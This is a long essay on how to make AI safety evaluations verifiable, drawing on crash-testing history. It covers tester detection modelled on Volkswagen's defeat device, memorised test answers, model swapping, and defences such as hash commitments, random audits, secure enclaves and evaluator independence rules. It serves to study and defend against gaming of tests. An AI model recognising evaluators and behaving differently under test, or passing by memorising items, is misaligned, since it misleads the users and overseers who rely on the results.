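A gap of five points between the declared and measured figures could easily be chance, because with 100 items and a true rate of 90%, the standard error is three points. A crash laboratory can hit the exact spot for which the carmaker made its prediction, but an AI developer that cannot see the hidden items must base its figure on other messages. If those messages were easier, the product would fall short of an honest prediction. Both sides would therefore have to write their items from the same published specification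 and grade them by the same rules.

Even so, the argument in July 2026 would have been different if Google had declared a share for each category beforehand, because readers could have compared its figures with the institute's. Some developers already publish suitable figures, as OpenAI did for its October 2025 update.

When a carmaker provides no head-impact predictions, Euro NCAP uses an older procedure from 2011. If an AI developer refused to declare anything, the evaluator would similarly have to test the categories without the developer's figures, as the institute does now.

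### How makers have prepared for known tests

Carmakers know in advance how most crash tests work, and some have prepared only for the specific conditions tested. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the United States introduced a test in which only a quarter of the car's width hits a barrier at 40 mph. IIHS ran it only on the driver's side, because a car on the road always has a driver but may have no passenger. Makers responded by changing the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned the top rating, "good".

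IIHS later ran passenger-side crash tests on seven small SUVs that had all earned a "good" rating on the driver's side (IIHS, *Small overlap gap*, 2016).

| Model | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
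| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

In the RAV4, the structure pushed up to 13 inches farther into the passenger's space than into the driver's, and a door opened. Once engineers removed the bumper covers, the RAV4 and the Rogue looked different on their two sides, but the Forester looked the same on both. It still did much worse on the passenger's side, so inspection alone would not have revealed every case. IIHS thinks makers probably used stronger or thicker metal on one side.

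Some differences in the table are not evidence of narrow preparation. IIHS says that normal variation between tests could explain the small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V, and that the supports for the steering wheel and pedals strengthen the driver's side of any car. The Encore's structure held up almost equally well on both sides, and the car lost its top rating because the dummy's head slid between two airbags.

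It would also be too harsh to say the makers were gaming the test. IIHS had encouraged them to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more cars quickly, and drivers were safer as a result. The scores misled only people who took "good" to describe the whole front of the car, but many buyers probably did, just as parents will assume that a good rating for a chatbot covers more than the exact messages in the test.

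IIHS already guarded against this in its roof-strength test, which measures one side of the car, chosen at random, so that makers have to reinforce both, according to Cars.com journalist Mays. For the front corner, it began testing the passenger's side as well. Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher* reports that from the 2018 model year, a car needed at least an "acceptable" result on that side to win the institute's highest award. In one later round, five of seven small SUVs rated "good" on the passenger's side, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*. The rounds covered different vehicles, but the result suggests that makers responded to the new test as they had to the old one.

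IIHS also tried a passenger-side version of an older test, in which 40% of the car's width hits the barrier. The CR-V and even the RAV4 did well. IIHS attributes this to carmakers selling these designs worldwide, because testers in countries that drive on the left already crash the other side. No one else was running the quarter-width test. Several AI evaluators with different specifications could protect users in the same way, because a developer that prepared narrowly for one would still do badly on the others' tests.

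In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests. In these tests a car follows a published pattern of speeds on rollers, and its steering wheel hardly moves. The software used such signs to detect a test, then ran the emissions controls at full strength. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted the deception. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the first evidence by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

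An AI developer could do something similar even if the prompts were secret, because its software could recognise the tester instead of the question. A new account that sends dozens of messages about suicide, drugs and vomiting does not look like an ordinary child's. Google's systems flagged many of the institute's accounts, though nothing suggests that Google gave those accounts better answers.

Evaluators could do the equivalent of driving on ordinary roads by sending some of the test items through established accounts with a normal history and comparing the scores with those from new accounts. If new accounts got 95 suitable answers out of 100 and established ones got 80, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance. It could have an innocent cause, such as personalisation, but the developer would have to explain it.

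### Steel, software and memorised answers

Public protocols have worked for cars despite these cases. According to the European Commission's page, cars with three or four stars are about 30% safer in collisions with other cars than those with two stars or no rating. This shows that the scores help predict safety in crashes outside the laboratory, although it does not prove that the tests caused the difference, since makers that did well may have cared more about safety anyway. A car body that survives a 40 mph impact with a barrier will usually do better at 38 mph, or against a tree, than one that does not, because the same steel absorbs the energy.

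A language model's test results may have no such connection to its performance on similar cases. The small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained on a mathematics test could recite its solutions but not solve the same problems with new numbers. Such memorisation has no real counterpart in a crash test. Chatbots sometimes generalise well and cars sometimes don't, as the RAV4 shows, but an evaluator can safely assume much less about an untested message than a crash laboratory can about an untested speed. That is a good reason to keep AI test items secret even though Euro NCAP publishes nearly everything.

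Euro NCAP also tests automatic braking, which depends on software that has to recognise pedestrians, cyclists and other cars. *Vision 2030* concedes that these track tests take place under "very idealised conditions" and cannot guarantee that the systems will work everywhere. Euro NCAP therefore plans to vary the lighting, the weather and the appearance of the dummy targets, though it admits that rain, fog and low sun are hard to test repeatably. AI evaluators face the same trade-off when they choose between single scripted messages, which anyone can repeat, and long conversations, which are closer to real use.

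Crash tests also cost far more than chatbot tests. In its first 20 years Euro NCAP tested about 1,800 cars for more than €160 million, or roughly €89,000 each, not counting the cars themselves. Each impact can damage parts that the laboratory then has to replace, so it makes sense to trust a maker's predictions for some 250 points and check ten. Sending a chatbot one more message costs almost nothing through an API, and even typing it into a consumer account takes only minutes. An AI evaluator can therefore check a much larger share of a developer's claims than Euro NCAP does. It should do so because its measurements are less certain, since a person or another model has to judge whether a reply to a frightened teenager was suitable, whereas an instrument measures HIC.

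The most serious difference is how long a result stays valid. The steel in a five-star car doesn't change while someone owns it, so Euro NCAP can revise its rules every three years without misleading many buyers. But *Vision 2030* says that software updates after sale are challenging "the concept of a valid rating", and promises a policy for updates that affect a car's performance. Chatbots have always had this problem. Euro NCAP gives each rating a period of validity, and an AI evaluator could do the same for a much shorter period, perhaps three months. It could extend the rating if a small new set of hidden items gave about the same result, and withdraw it early if the developer announced a new model.

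## Proving that a hidden test was fixed in advance and run as described

A carmaker can send someone to watch Euro NCAP prepare a crash test, but a developer that watched an evaluator type in hidden prompts would learn the prompts. The evaluator needs another way to prove that it ran the test it describes. The technique that will help depends on which of four claims a sceptic doubts.

| Claim | Technique | What the technique cannot show |
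|---|---|---|
| The evaluator fixed the items before it had results | A commitment with a reliable date | That the evaluator had not already tried the items in private |
| It counted every result | A committed plan and a register of runs | That there were no runs outside the register |
| It tested the model it names | Attestation or a zero-knowledge proof | That users get the same model |
| The items stayed private | A secure enclave | That nobody leaked them before or after the run |

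Attestation is signed proof of which software a machine is running. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove mathematically that they did a calculation correctly while keeping chosen parts of it secret.

### Committing to a test

An evaluator can commit to a test in six steps:

1. It puts the items, the grading rules and the analysis plan into one file. The plan states the number of runs per item, the threshold, and the reasons for which the evaluator may drop an item.
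2. It generates a long random number and keeps it secret.
3. It runs the number and the file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short fingerprint, or hash. A common one, SHA-256, gives 64 characters.
4. It publishes the hash, with a date that someone else can vouch for.
5. It runs the test.
6. When it retires the items, it publishes the file and the random number. Anyone can then repeat step 3 and compare the result with the published hash.

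Changing a single comma in the file would produce a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. An evaluator that loosened a grading rule after seeing the answers would therefore be caught at step 6. For this reason, contributors to PeerBench, the design for single-use tests, commit to the scoring program as well as the items.

The random number prevents anyone from working out the test items by guessing. Nobody could guess a whole test, but an evaluator that wants to reveal items one at a time has to hash each of them separately, and some are only a few words long. If the hashes covered only the messages, Google could hash all its recent search traffic and find the test items by looking for matches. If each item is hashed with a different secret random number, Google would have to guess that number too, which is practically impossible.

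A commitment published on May 19 shows that the items existed by then, but the evaluator could have tried 10,000 messages in April and kept the ones on which the product did worst. Similarly, Consumers Union could have made a genuine commitment to its altered course before the Samurai's April 26 runs. An evaluator can rule out private trials of a new model by committing before anyone outside the developer has access to it. For a product that is already live, the better check is a parallel set of messages that another team writes from the same specification. If the evaluator had kept only the worst messages, the product would probably do much better on the parallel set.

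An evaluator could also publish several commitments with different thresholds and later reveal only the most convenient one. It should therefore announce beforehand where it will publish the one valid commitment for each test.

### Opening one item with a Merkle tree

A Merkle tree, which arranges hashes in pairs, lets the evaluator reveal one item and prove that it belonged to the original set without publishing the rest of the file.

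For a test with four items, the evaluator hashes each item with a different random number to get A, B, C and D. It then hashes A and B together to get AB, and C and D together to get CD. Finally, it hashes AB and CD together and publishes only this last hash, called the root.

To open the third item, the evaluator reveals the item, its random number, and the hashes D and AB. An inspector calculates C from the item and its random number, then CD from C and D, and then the root from AB and CD. If the result matches the published root, the item was in the set. The inspector learns nothing about the wording of the other three.

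Each doubling of the test adds one hash to this proof. A test with 2,624 items needs 12 hashes, because 2,624 is between 2¹¹ and 2¹², and they take up only 384 bytes. The root does not reveal the number of items, so the evaluator has to commit to that number as well.

Publishing a plain list of the item hashes also works, and is good enough for tests of the size that safety evaluators run. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, by Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), describes a system in which the list takes about 67 bytes per item, or 176 kilobytes for 2,624 items. They leave a Merkle version for future work.

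### How many items an inspector should open

Suppose 5% of the items in a large set are defective, for instance because the grading rule requires a referral that the message doesn't call for. The chance that 59 randomly chosen items are all sound is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. Opening 59 random items therefore gives an inspector a just over 95% chance of finding at least one defect, if the inspector recognises a defect on reading it.

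| Share of defective items | Random items to open for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

If none of the 59 items is defective, the evaluator can reasonably say that fewer than 5% of all its items are. If one is defective, the share in the whole set could be well under 5% or as high as about 8%.

Five percent could overturn AI Mode's narrow pass on suicide, but not AI Overview's failure on crisis disclosures, where it scored 58%. To dispute a result that low, Google would do better to open only the failures. AI Overview failed about 90 of the 214 disclosures, and 11 fair failures are enough to miss the threshold, so Google would have to show that at least 80 of the 90 were unfair.

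Suppose Google was right and only ten of the 90 failures were fair. The probability that two failures drawn at random were both fair would be (10/90) × (9/89), or about 1%. For three it would be about 0.1%. So if the institute had committed to its items, answers and marks, and clinicians found three randomly drawn failures fair, Google could hardly maintain that the verdict was wrong for this test. The draw has to be random because the institute might otherwise have picked three of the ten fair ones.

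Once the evaluator makes an item public, it can no longer be used in the hidden test. Opening 59 of 2,624 items uses up about 2% of the test. To have the same chance of finding a defect in a category of 214 items, an inspector would need to open about 50, or nearly a quarter of them. An inspector bound to secrecy can read the items without using them up, but the public then has to trust the inspector.

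### Who draws the sample

An evaluator shouldn't draw its own sample, since it knows which items to avoid. In a dispute, the simplest solution is for the developer to choose the item numbers after the evaluator has published its commitment, because the developer can't see the items and has no reason to help the evaluator. This won't satisfy someone who suspects both of them, for example because the developer paid for the test.

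Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff designed their system, NoCherry, for such cases. It carries out the kind of audit that the PeerBench proposal, which Wolff co-wrote, had only sketched. The evaluator signs its list of hashes and sends it to several independent servers, which record when it arrived. The sample then depends on a random number from drand, a public network that issues a new one every three seconds. NoCherry uses a number that doesn't yet exist when the servers accept the list, so the evaluator can't adjust the list to suit the draw. Anyone can later check the servers' signed receipts and work out which items the evaluator had to open, and any of those it didn't open count as failures.

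An evaluator could still cheat by registering the same items several times, with trivial changes, and showing only the draw that exposed the fewest bad items. Karamuk and colleagues calculate the effect for 1,000 items, ten of them bad, when 100 are drawn at random and opened. A single draw misses all ten bad items 35% of the time, but at least one of five draws misses them all 88% of the time. Developers gain in the same way when they test many versions of a model and publish the best score.

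The remedy is to agree on a name for the audit beforehand and have each server accept only one list under that name. This works if at least one of the required servers is honest. The drawback is that a breakdown at one server can make an honest audit fail. A second try isn't allowed, because it would also let a cheater abandon an unfavorable draw. In 630 trials on local servers, every accepted list used the correct random number, but nobody has yet used the current version in a real audit.

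A random sample also provides no information about items the evaluator left off the list. If the evaluator wrote 300 crisis messages and committed to only the 214 it expected to cause the most trouble, all 214 could pass inspection.

### Proving that every result counted

A committed list makes it harder to drop results, because readers who know a test has 2,624 items can expect 2,624 verdicts. But it does not reveal repeated attempts. Suppose a product mishandles a message in 10% of runs. An evaluator that sends the message three times and keeps the worst answer will record a failure 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³), even though the items, the rules and the number of verdicts all match the commitment.

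The evaluator can make this harder by registering each run before it starts and committing to the answers every evening. It would then have to explain any registered run that has no results. An evaluator that uses an API could also show its invoices to an auditor, who could check whether it paid for many more messages than it reported. On consumer accounts, only the developer could count the messages, and it would need to know which accounts the evaluator used. That would let it read the prompts.

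Scores need a commitment too. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) reports a pilot study in which AI graders changed some of their scores when they were no longer grading blind. It proposes that graders commit to their scores while still blind and reveal them later, with the commitments recorded on a blockchain. For a single evaluator, an ordinary dated commitment would serve the same purpose.

### Secure enclaves and attestation

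Commitments leave open which model gave the answers and who saw the prompts. A secure enclave can help with both, because the model and the prompts meet inside a machine whose operator cannot read its memory. It works as follows:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate for it.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory.
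3. The chip and the software hash each layer of software as it loads.
4. The chip signs the hashes. This signed record is the attestation.
5. The developer and the evaluator each check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed on.
6. Only then does the developer send in the encrypted model and the evaluator the encrypted prompts.

A hash identifies a program without revealing what it does. An enclave could truthfully attest that it is running a program that copies every prompt to the developer. Both sides therefore have to read the code, or have someone they trust read it. They also need a reproducible build, so that anyone who compiles the public source code gets the same program and hash. Without one, they can tell only that the program hasn't changed, not that it came from the code they read.

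Researchers have extracted secrets from enclaves by watching patterns in the encrypted memory, and have attacked them by sending malicious interrupts or misleading the processor about where its data are stored. Manufacturers fix such faults, and the attestation includes software versions, so users can refuse a machine that lacks the fix.

### What Attestable Audits measured

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working version at the University of Cambridge. The enclave loads the model, the test items and the grading program, runs the test, and releases a single overall result. It also signs a statement, for a public log, that links this result to the hashes of the model and the test. The model's provider does not see the test items, and the test's provider does not see the model.

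The researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. Their enclave worked only with ordinary processors, not the graphics processors (GPUs) that normally run language models. To fit the model into memory, they compressed it by storing its numbers less precisely. They used the uncompressed model for the comparison on a GPU.

| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, no enclave |
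|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Correct answers, general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The paper reports that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but this ratio matches the cost of an ordinary processor without an enclave ($2.61, against $0.12 for the GPU). By the table's figures, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU and was 110 times slower.

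Running a test with 2,624 answers of 300 tokens each in this enclave would take about five days and cost about $46, which an evaluator could easily afford. The main obstacle was memory, since even an 8-billion-parameter model did not fit without compression, and the most capable commercial models are far larger.

Compression also weakens the result. The enclave can attest that a compressed model came from a certain original, and Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could then audit the compressed model and deploy the original. But this attestation doesn't show that the two models behave the same way, and the compressed model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on the knowledge questions, partly because of the lost precision.

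The single overall result is also hard for a developer to contest. Everyone can verify that the grading program gave a score of, say, 58%, but nobody can see which answers failed or why. An evaluator could keep the individual answers and marks encrypted and give an independent reviewer the key.

Schnabl and colleagues also consider running the same audit on enclaves from several makers, so that readers can rely on whichever maker they trust. This makes a result harder to fake, but it also makes the prompts more likely to leak, because breaking any one enclave exposes them.

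### The Gemini pilots of 2026

Enclaves on GPUs remove much of the speed problem. On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced that outside evaluators had used a GPU enclave to test a commercial Gemini model without either side seeing the other's secrets. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and two pilots with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models.

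| Organisation | Part in the pilots |
|---|---|
| Google | Supplied the model and the cloud service that hosted the enclave |
| MLCommons | Supplied unused prompts from AILuminate |
| AVERI (AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute) | Encrypted those prompts, decrypted the answers and judged them |
| Singapore's AI safety institute | Ran a second evaluation with its own private prompts |
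| OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software | Supplied PySyft, the program that managed approvals and transfers |

The AILuminate prompts came from the benchmark's reserve, which no model had processed. They covered weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's prompts were meant to draw out content harmful in that country's context.

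The enclave for the AILuminate pilot ran on an NVIDIA H100, a GPU that can encrypt the data it is processing, and an Intel processor with similar protection. In the general procedure, each side submits its code, reviews the other's and approves the run. Either side may hide parts of its code if a checking program confirms that those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out. Whoever starts the enclave can switch it off but has no other special powers. Trask and colleagues cite an NVIDIA estimate that the protection slows the GPU by less than 5%.

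The method grew out of a 2024 trial, described in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, that Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues carried out with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI. The trial used public substitutes for secret material. GPT-2, an old model, replaced Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset replaced the institute's data. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The transfers and computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and the participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run. In 2026, too, legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing power.

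#### What AVERI still had to take on trust

*Double Blind Evals* acknowledges three weaknesses in the Gemini pilots. First, Google's software for running the model included private components that would have taken too much engineering work to remove, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of the code or confirm that it used only approved functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Second, although the enclave's operating system is open source and outside parties have validated its build process, outsiders could not rebuild it and get the same hash, because each build includes Google's private signing keys. Third, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

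These weaknesses are more serious in combination. According to the paper, an enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude against them. A hospital renting a server can comfortably assume this, since the cloud provider has little to gain from reading its records. In the pilots, however, the cloud provider was Google, which was also the developer from which AVERI wanted to hide its prompts. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the prompts, and doing so would have been much harder than reading prompts that arrive through an API. But an evaluator that distrusted Google would still have had to trust it on several points.

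Using another company's cloud would help. The 2024 trial ran on Microsoft's cloud, and Google could in principle send an encrypted Gemini model there. Google would then depend on Microsoft and the chip manufacturers to protect one of its most valuable assets.

The paper includes no scores and does not give the number of prompts. It labels the AILuminate version as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another. Half of its 30 authors list Google as an employer, and the others belong to the organisations that took part. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) refers readers to the paper for the findings and gives no scores. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* has none either. The pilots showed that organisations with rival interests can agree on such a test and complete it, but these accounts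 give readers no finding about Gemini's safety to check.

If AVERI had published a score, the attestation would have confirmed what the model said but not the marks, because AVERI's staff judged the answers themselves. A developer that disputed the marks would still need someone to look at the answers.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

An enclave's users have to trust the company that made the chip. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. The developer publishes a commitment to its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. For each answer, the developer produces a proof that a model with those weights gave that answer to the prompt. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights.

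Zero-knowledge proofs of this kind could stop a developer from secretly substituting a safer model during a test, and could keep the prompts from the public. They don't hide the prompts from the developer, which has to run the model on them to produce the proofs. The evaluator needs a separate commitment to show that it fixed its items in advance.

For now, these proof systems are too slow for most evaluations. Schnabl and colleagues call one such system orders of magnitude slower than their enclave approach, which was itself slow. Suppose that proving an answer took 1,000 times as long as generating it. An answer that normally takes ten seconds would then need almost three hours, and a test with 2,624 answers would take one machine about ten months, by which time the developer would probably have replaced the model.

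### Products that do not fit in an enclave

All these methods work best on a model that a developer can load onto one machine, but parents want to know about the deployed product. *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, from the Singapore-based AI Verify Foundation, describes a pilot that required outside testers to examine the whole application, not only the underlying model. A test run in an enclave covers only the model and whatever software the developer loads with it. If AVERI had published a poor score for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Google could have replied, as OpenAI did to CCDH, that the consumer product has additional safeguards.

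A developer could also load its filters and standing instructions into the enclave. That might work for a simple chatbot, but AI Overview summarises web pages that Google Search has just found, and Google could not realistically put its search index into an enclave. The result would also depend on the developer loading the same filters that its users get. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, warn that a developer may be tempted to release a different version from the one tested, because the version that does best in the test may be less useful to customers.

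The last step of *Attestable Audits* addresses such swaps. The product runs in an enclave, and each reply comes with proof that it came from the model that passed the audit. But any update to the model changes its hash, so a model updated every week would need a new audit every week. The enclave could repeat the hidden test automatically without showing the developer any items. The developer would still see a new score each week, so the evaluator would have to limit what those scores reveal about the items, perhaps with a method like Thresholdout.

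Google complained that it could not verify many of the institute's responses. A simpler remedy, which needs no enclave, is for the developer to digitally sign every reply in its consumer app. The signature would cover the user's message, everything the app displayed, the time and the software version. An evaluator could then prove to a reviewer that AI Overview gave a certain answer, and Google could expose a forged one. The developer would have to cooperate, and a signature on one bad answer would not show how many good ones the evaluator had left out.

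A perfect record of a test can't make up for badly chosen items. The ambiguous instruction in ADL's 2025 questions would have produced a valid hash and run normally in an enclave. MLCommons cautions that a good result on its benchmark does not mean a model is safe, and that experts wrote the prompts to be clear-cut and easy to assess, so they are not real users' messages. Somebody has to read a hidden message to decide whether it resembles what a troubled 15-year-old would write, and the developer will want a say in choosing that person.

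## Who may see the questions and who settles the dispute

The Youth AI Safety Institute decides disputes about its own ratings. Under Common Sense Media's published method, the institute asks a company for information before testing and shows it the findings before publication. The institute considers feedback on factual matters, but the company can't approve or edit the report. If the company changes the product in the meantime, the institute notes this in the report.

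This procedure takes little time and stops a company from suppressing a bad rating. But the institute rules on every objection to its own work, and its method provides no outside appeal. To make its ratings more contestable, an evaluator could let a few of the developer's staff read the items in confidence, ask a neutral expert to inspect them, or accept the decisions of a panel that can order a correction or a retest.

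| Arrangement | What the developer learns | What the evaluator learns | Who can block a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment before publication | The draft findings and the prompts quoted in them | Factual errors and recent fixes | The evaluator |
| Confidential access for the developer | Every item and answer, through a few named readers | Objections to particular items | The evaluator |
| Inspection by a neutral expert | The expert's verdicts, by code number | The same verdicts | The evaluator, unless it has agreed to accept them |
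| Panel | The panel's decision and reasons | The same decision, and the developer's evidence | Only the panel |

None of the four gives the developer a right to stop publication, but all of them can give it time beforehand, which it can use to patch its product.

### Control over what evaluators publish

A developer that reads a report before publication can point out mistakes, but it may also want to remove trade secrets or fix a fault before others learn of it. In September 2026 AI companies were promising to give outside evaluators access to their offices and internal systems, an arrangement called embedded evaluation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence".

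In private, however, both companies sought significant control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (October 13, 2026). The companies feared that evaluators would take their secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

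Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what outside evaluators publish until at least October 5, but by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, also reports the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and what to publish. It keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

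Anthropic's exception for new firms is the more worrying of these terms because the right to approve a report includes the right to block it. New firms are also poorly placed to resist, since they have no reputation yet and probably want to be invited back. OpenAI's approach leaves the finding in place but can remove the evidence for it. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies regard as crucial intellectual property.

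OpenAI had set out its general position on September 22 in seven principles for outside assessments. The principles give companies time to fix problems before publication and allow them to request redactions, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This delay makes sense when publication would show criminals how to exploit a fault, as with a trick that gets past a model's safeguards. It makes less sense when a chatbot ignores suicidal messages, because publishing that finding would let parents act at once and wouldn't help anyone cause harm.

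The evaluators had already published their own terms in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed on September 18. The signatories asked for full editorial control, access equal to that of a company's highly privileged employees, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. They would accept only temporary redactions to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Since they accept redactions for intellectual property, they and the companies disagree more about who decides what to redact than about whether to redact at all.

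In November OpenAI reached agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It may publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

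Critics consider the access too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

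Apollo's right to report a refusal is worth copying because it prevents a company from hiding that it blocked evidence. The institute could apply the same rule to itself by publishing every correction Google requested and explaining why it accepted or rejected each one.

### AEF-1 and the independence of evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve evaluation organisations, also has a formal standard called AEF-1, which includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. The standard dates from December 2025, according to *Governance*, a web page of Transluce, the nonprofit that founded and chairs the Forum. SecureBio, a Forum member that tests models for biological risks and helped write the standard, explains how it applies the conditions.

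| Subject | SecureBio's practice |
|---|---|
| Access | It tests versions close to the released product, requests others without safety filters, and reports publicly if its access was insufficient |
| Money | It charges some companies for the cost of a test, discloses this, and refuses funding that depends on the result |
| Methods and conclusions | It chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the wording of its public reports |
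| Comment before publication | Developers can identify confidential business information but cannot remove unfavourable results |
| Redactions | It states whether they materially affect the conclusions |

SecureBio never shares one set of tasks with anyone outside the organization, and it compares models' scores on this set with their scores on its other tasks. It gives developers only overall statistics so that they can't identify particular tasks and prepare for them. SecureBio publishes corrections when it finds errors, but a developer who sees only overall statistics would have trouble pointing out a specific error to dispute.

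Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objected on November 28 that many of the Forum's members share staff, board members and donors with the AI industry and with charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much work on AI risk. People involved in the Forum replied by pointing him to AEF-1. He read it and criticised it five days later.

Bak-Coleman (2026) mainly argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the checklist omits conflicts of interest that other fields routinely cover. Its employment question covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor, not those whose job there ended last month or starts next month. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman cites a METR assessment of Anthropic in which one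 evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the checklist correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.

AEF-1 also bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that the standard would require Goodfire to disclose any stake Anthropic still holds, and that the announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control. He adds that AEF-1 can't prevent evaluators from softening a report in the hope of future access.

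Bak-Coleman's criticism of the checklist is convincing, and the Forum could address much of it by adding a few questions about past and future jobs. It is less convincing when applied to the whole standard, which also contains a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts. His source for the job talks is the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR did tell readers about them. But a general duty relies on evaluators to recognise their own conflicts, and a specific question leaves less room for self-deception.

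Hidden items make doubts about bias harder to dispel, because a sceptic can't read the questions to see whether they were easy. The institute's funders include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, and Common Sense Media's *We're crash-testing AI* also lists John Giannandrea, who once ran search and AI at Google, among the institute's advisers. A sceptic could cite the funders as grounds for suspecting bias against Google, or the adviser as grounds for suspecting bias in its favour, but couldn't check either suspicion against the prompts.

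Other ways of paying evaluators would help. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it but says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). It also says, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that evaluators should hold no equity in it. Donations fund METR, though the companies it tests have given it free access to their models. But evaluators can depend on companies for more than money, and even one with a large endowment would still need an invitation to test an unreleased model. The institute doesn't need an invitation, since anyone can open a Google account.

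### The aptitude test at Detroit Edison

During an embedded evaluation, the evaluator is a visitor and the company has secrets to protect. When a developer asks to see hidden test items, the evaluator has the secrets and can demand the protections that Anthropic and OpenAI discussed. If a Google employee read the institute's prompts in confidence, an institute researcher could sit in the room, and the employee could stay off the Search team until the institute had retired those prompts. These precautions would keep the employee from copying the prompts, but the employee could still remember them. An engineer who has read thirty messages about purging will probably think of them when a colleague asks how to improve the crisis filter.

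The US Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979). In 1971 the electricity company Detroit Edison gave aptitude tests to applicants for six instrument technician jobs at its power plant in Monroe, Michigan. None of the applicants from the local bargaining unit scored high enough, and the company gave the jobs to other people. The union filed a grievance and asked for the questions, the answer sheets and the scores.

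The company supplied studies of the tests' validity and offered the scores of any employee who consented. It refused to give the union the questions, because employees who saw them could prepare for the next test. Instead it offered to show the questions and answer sheets to a psychologist of the union's choice, who would have to keep them secret. The union declined, and the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces American labour law, ordered the company to give the questions and answer sheets directly to the union. Under the order, the union could not copy the tests or show them to employees, and had to return them after the arbitration.

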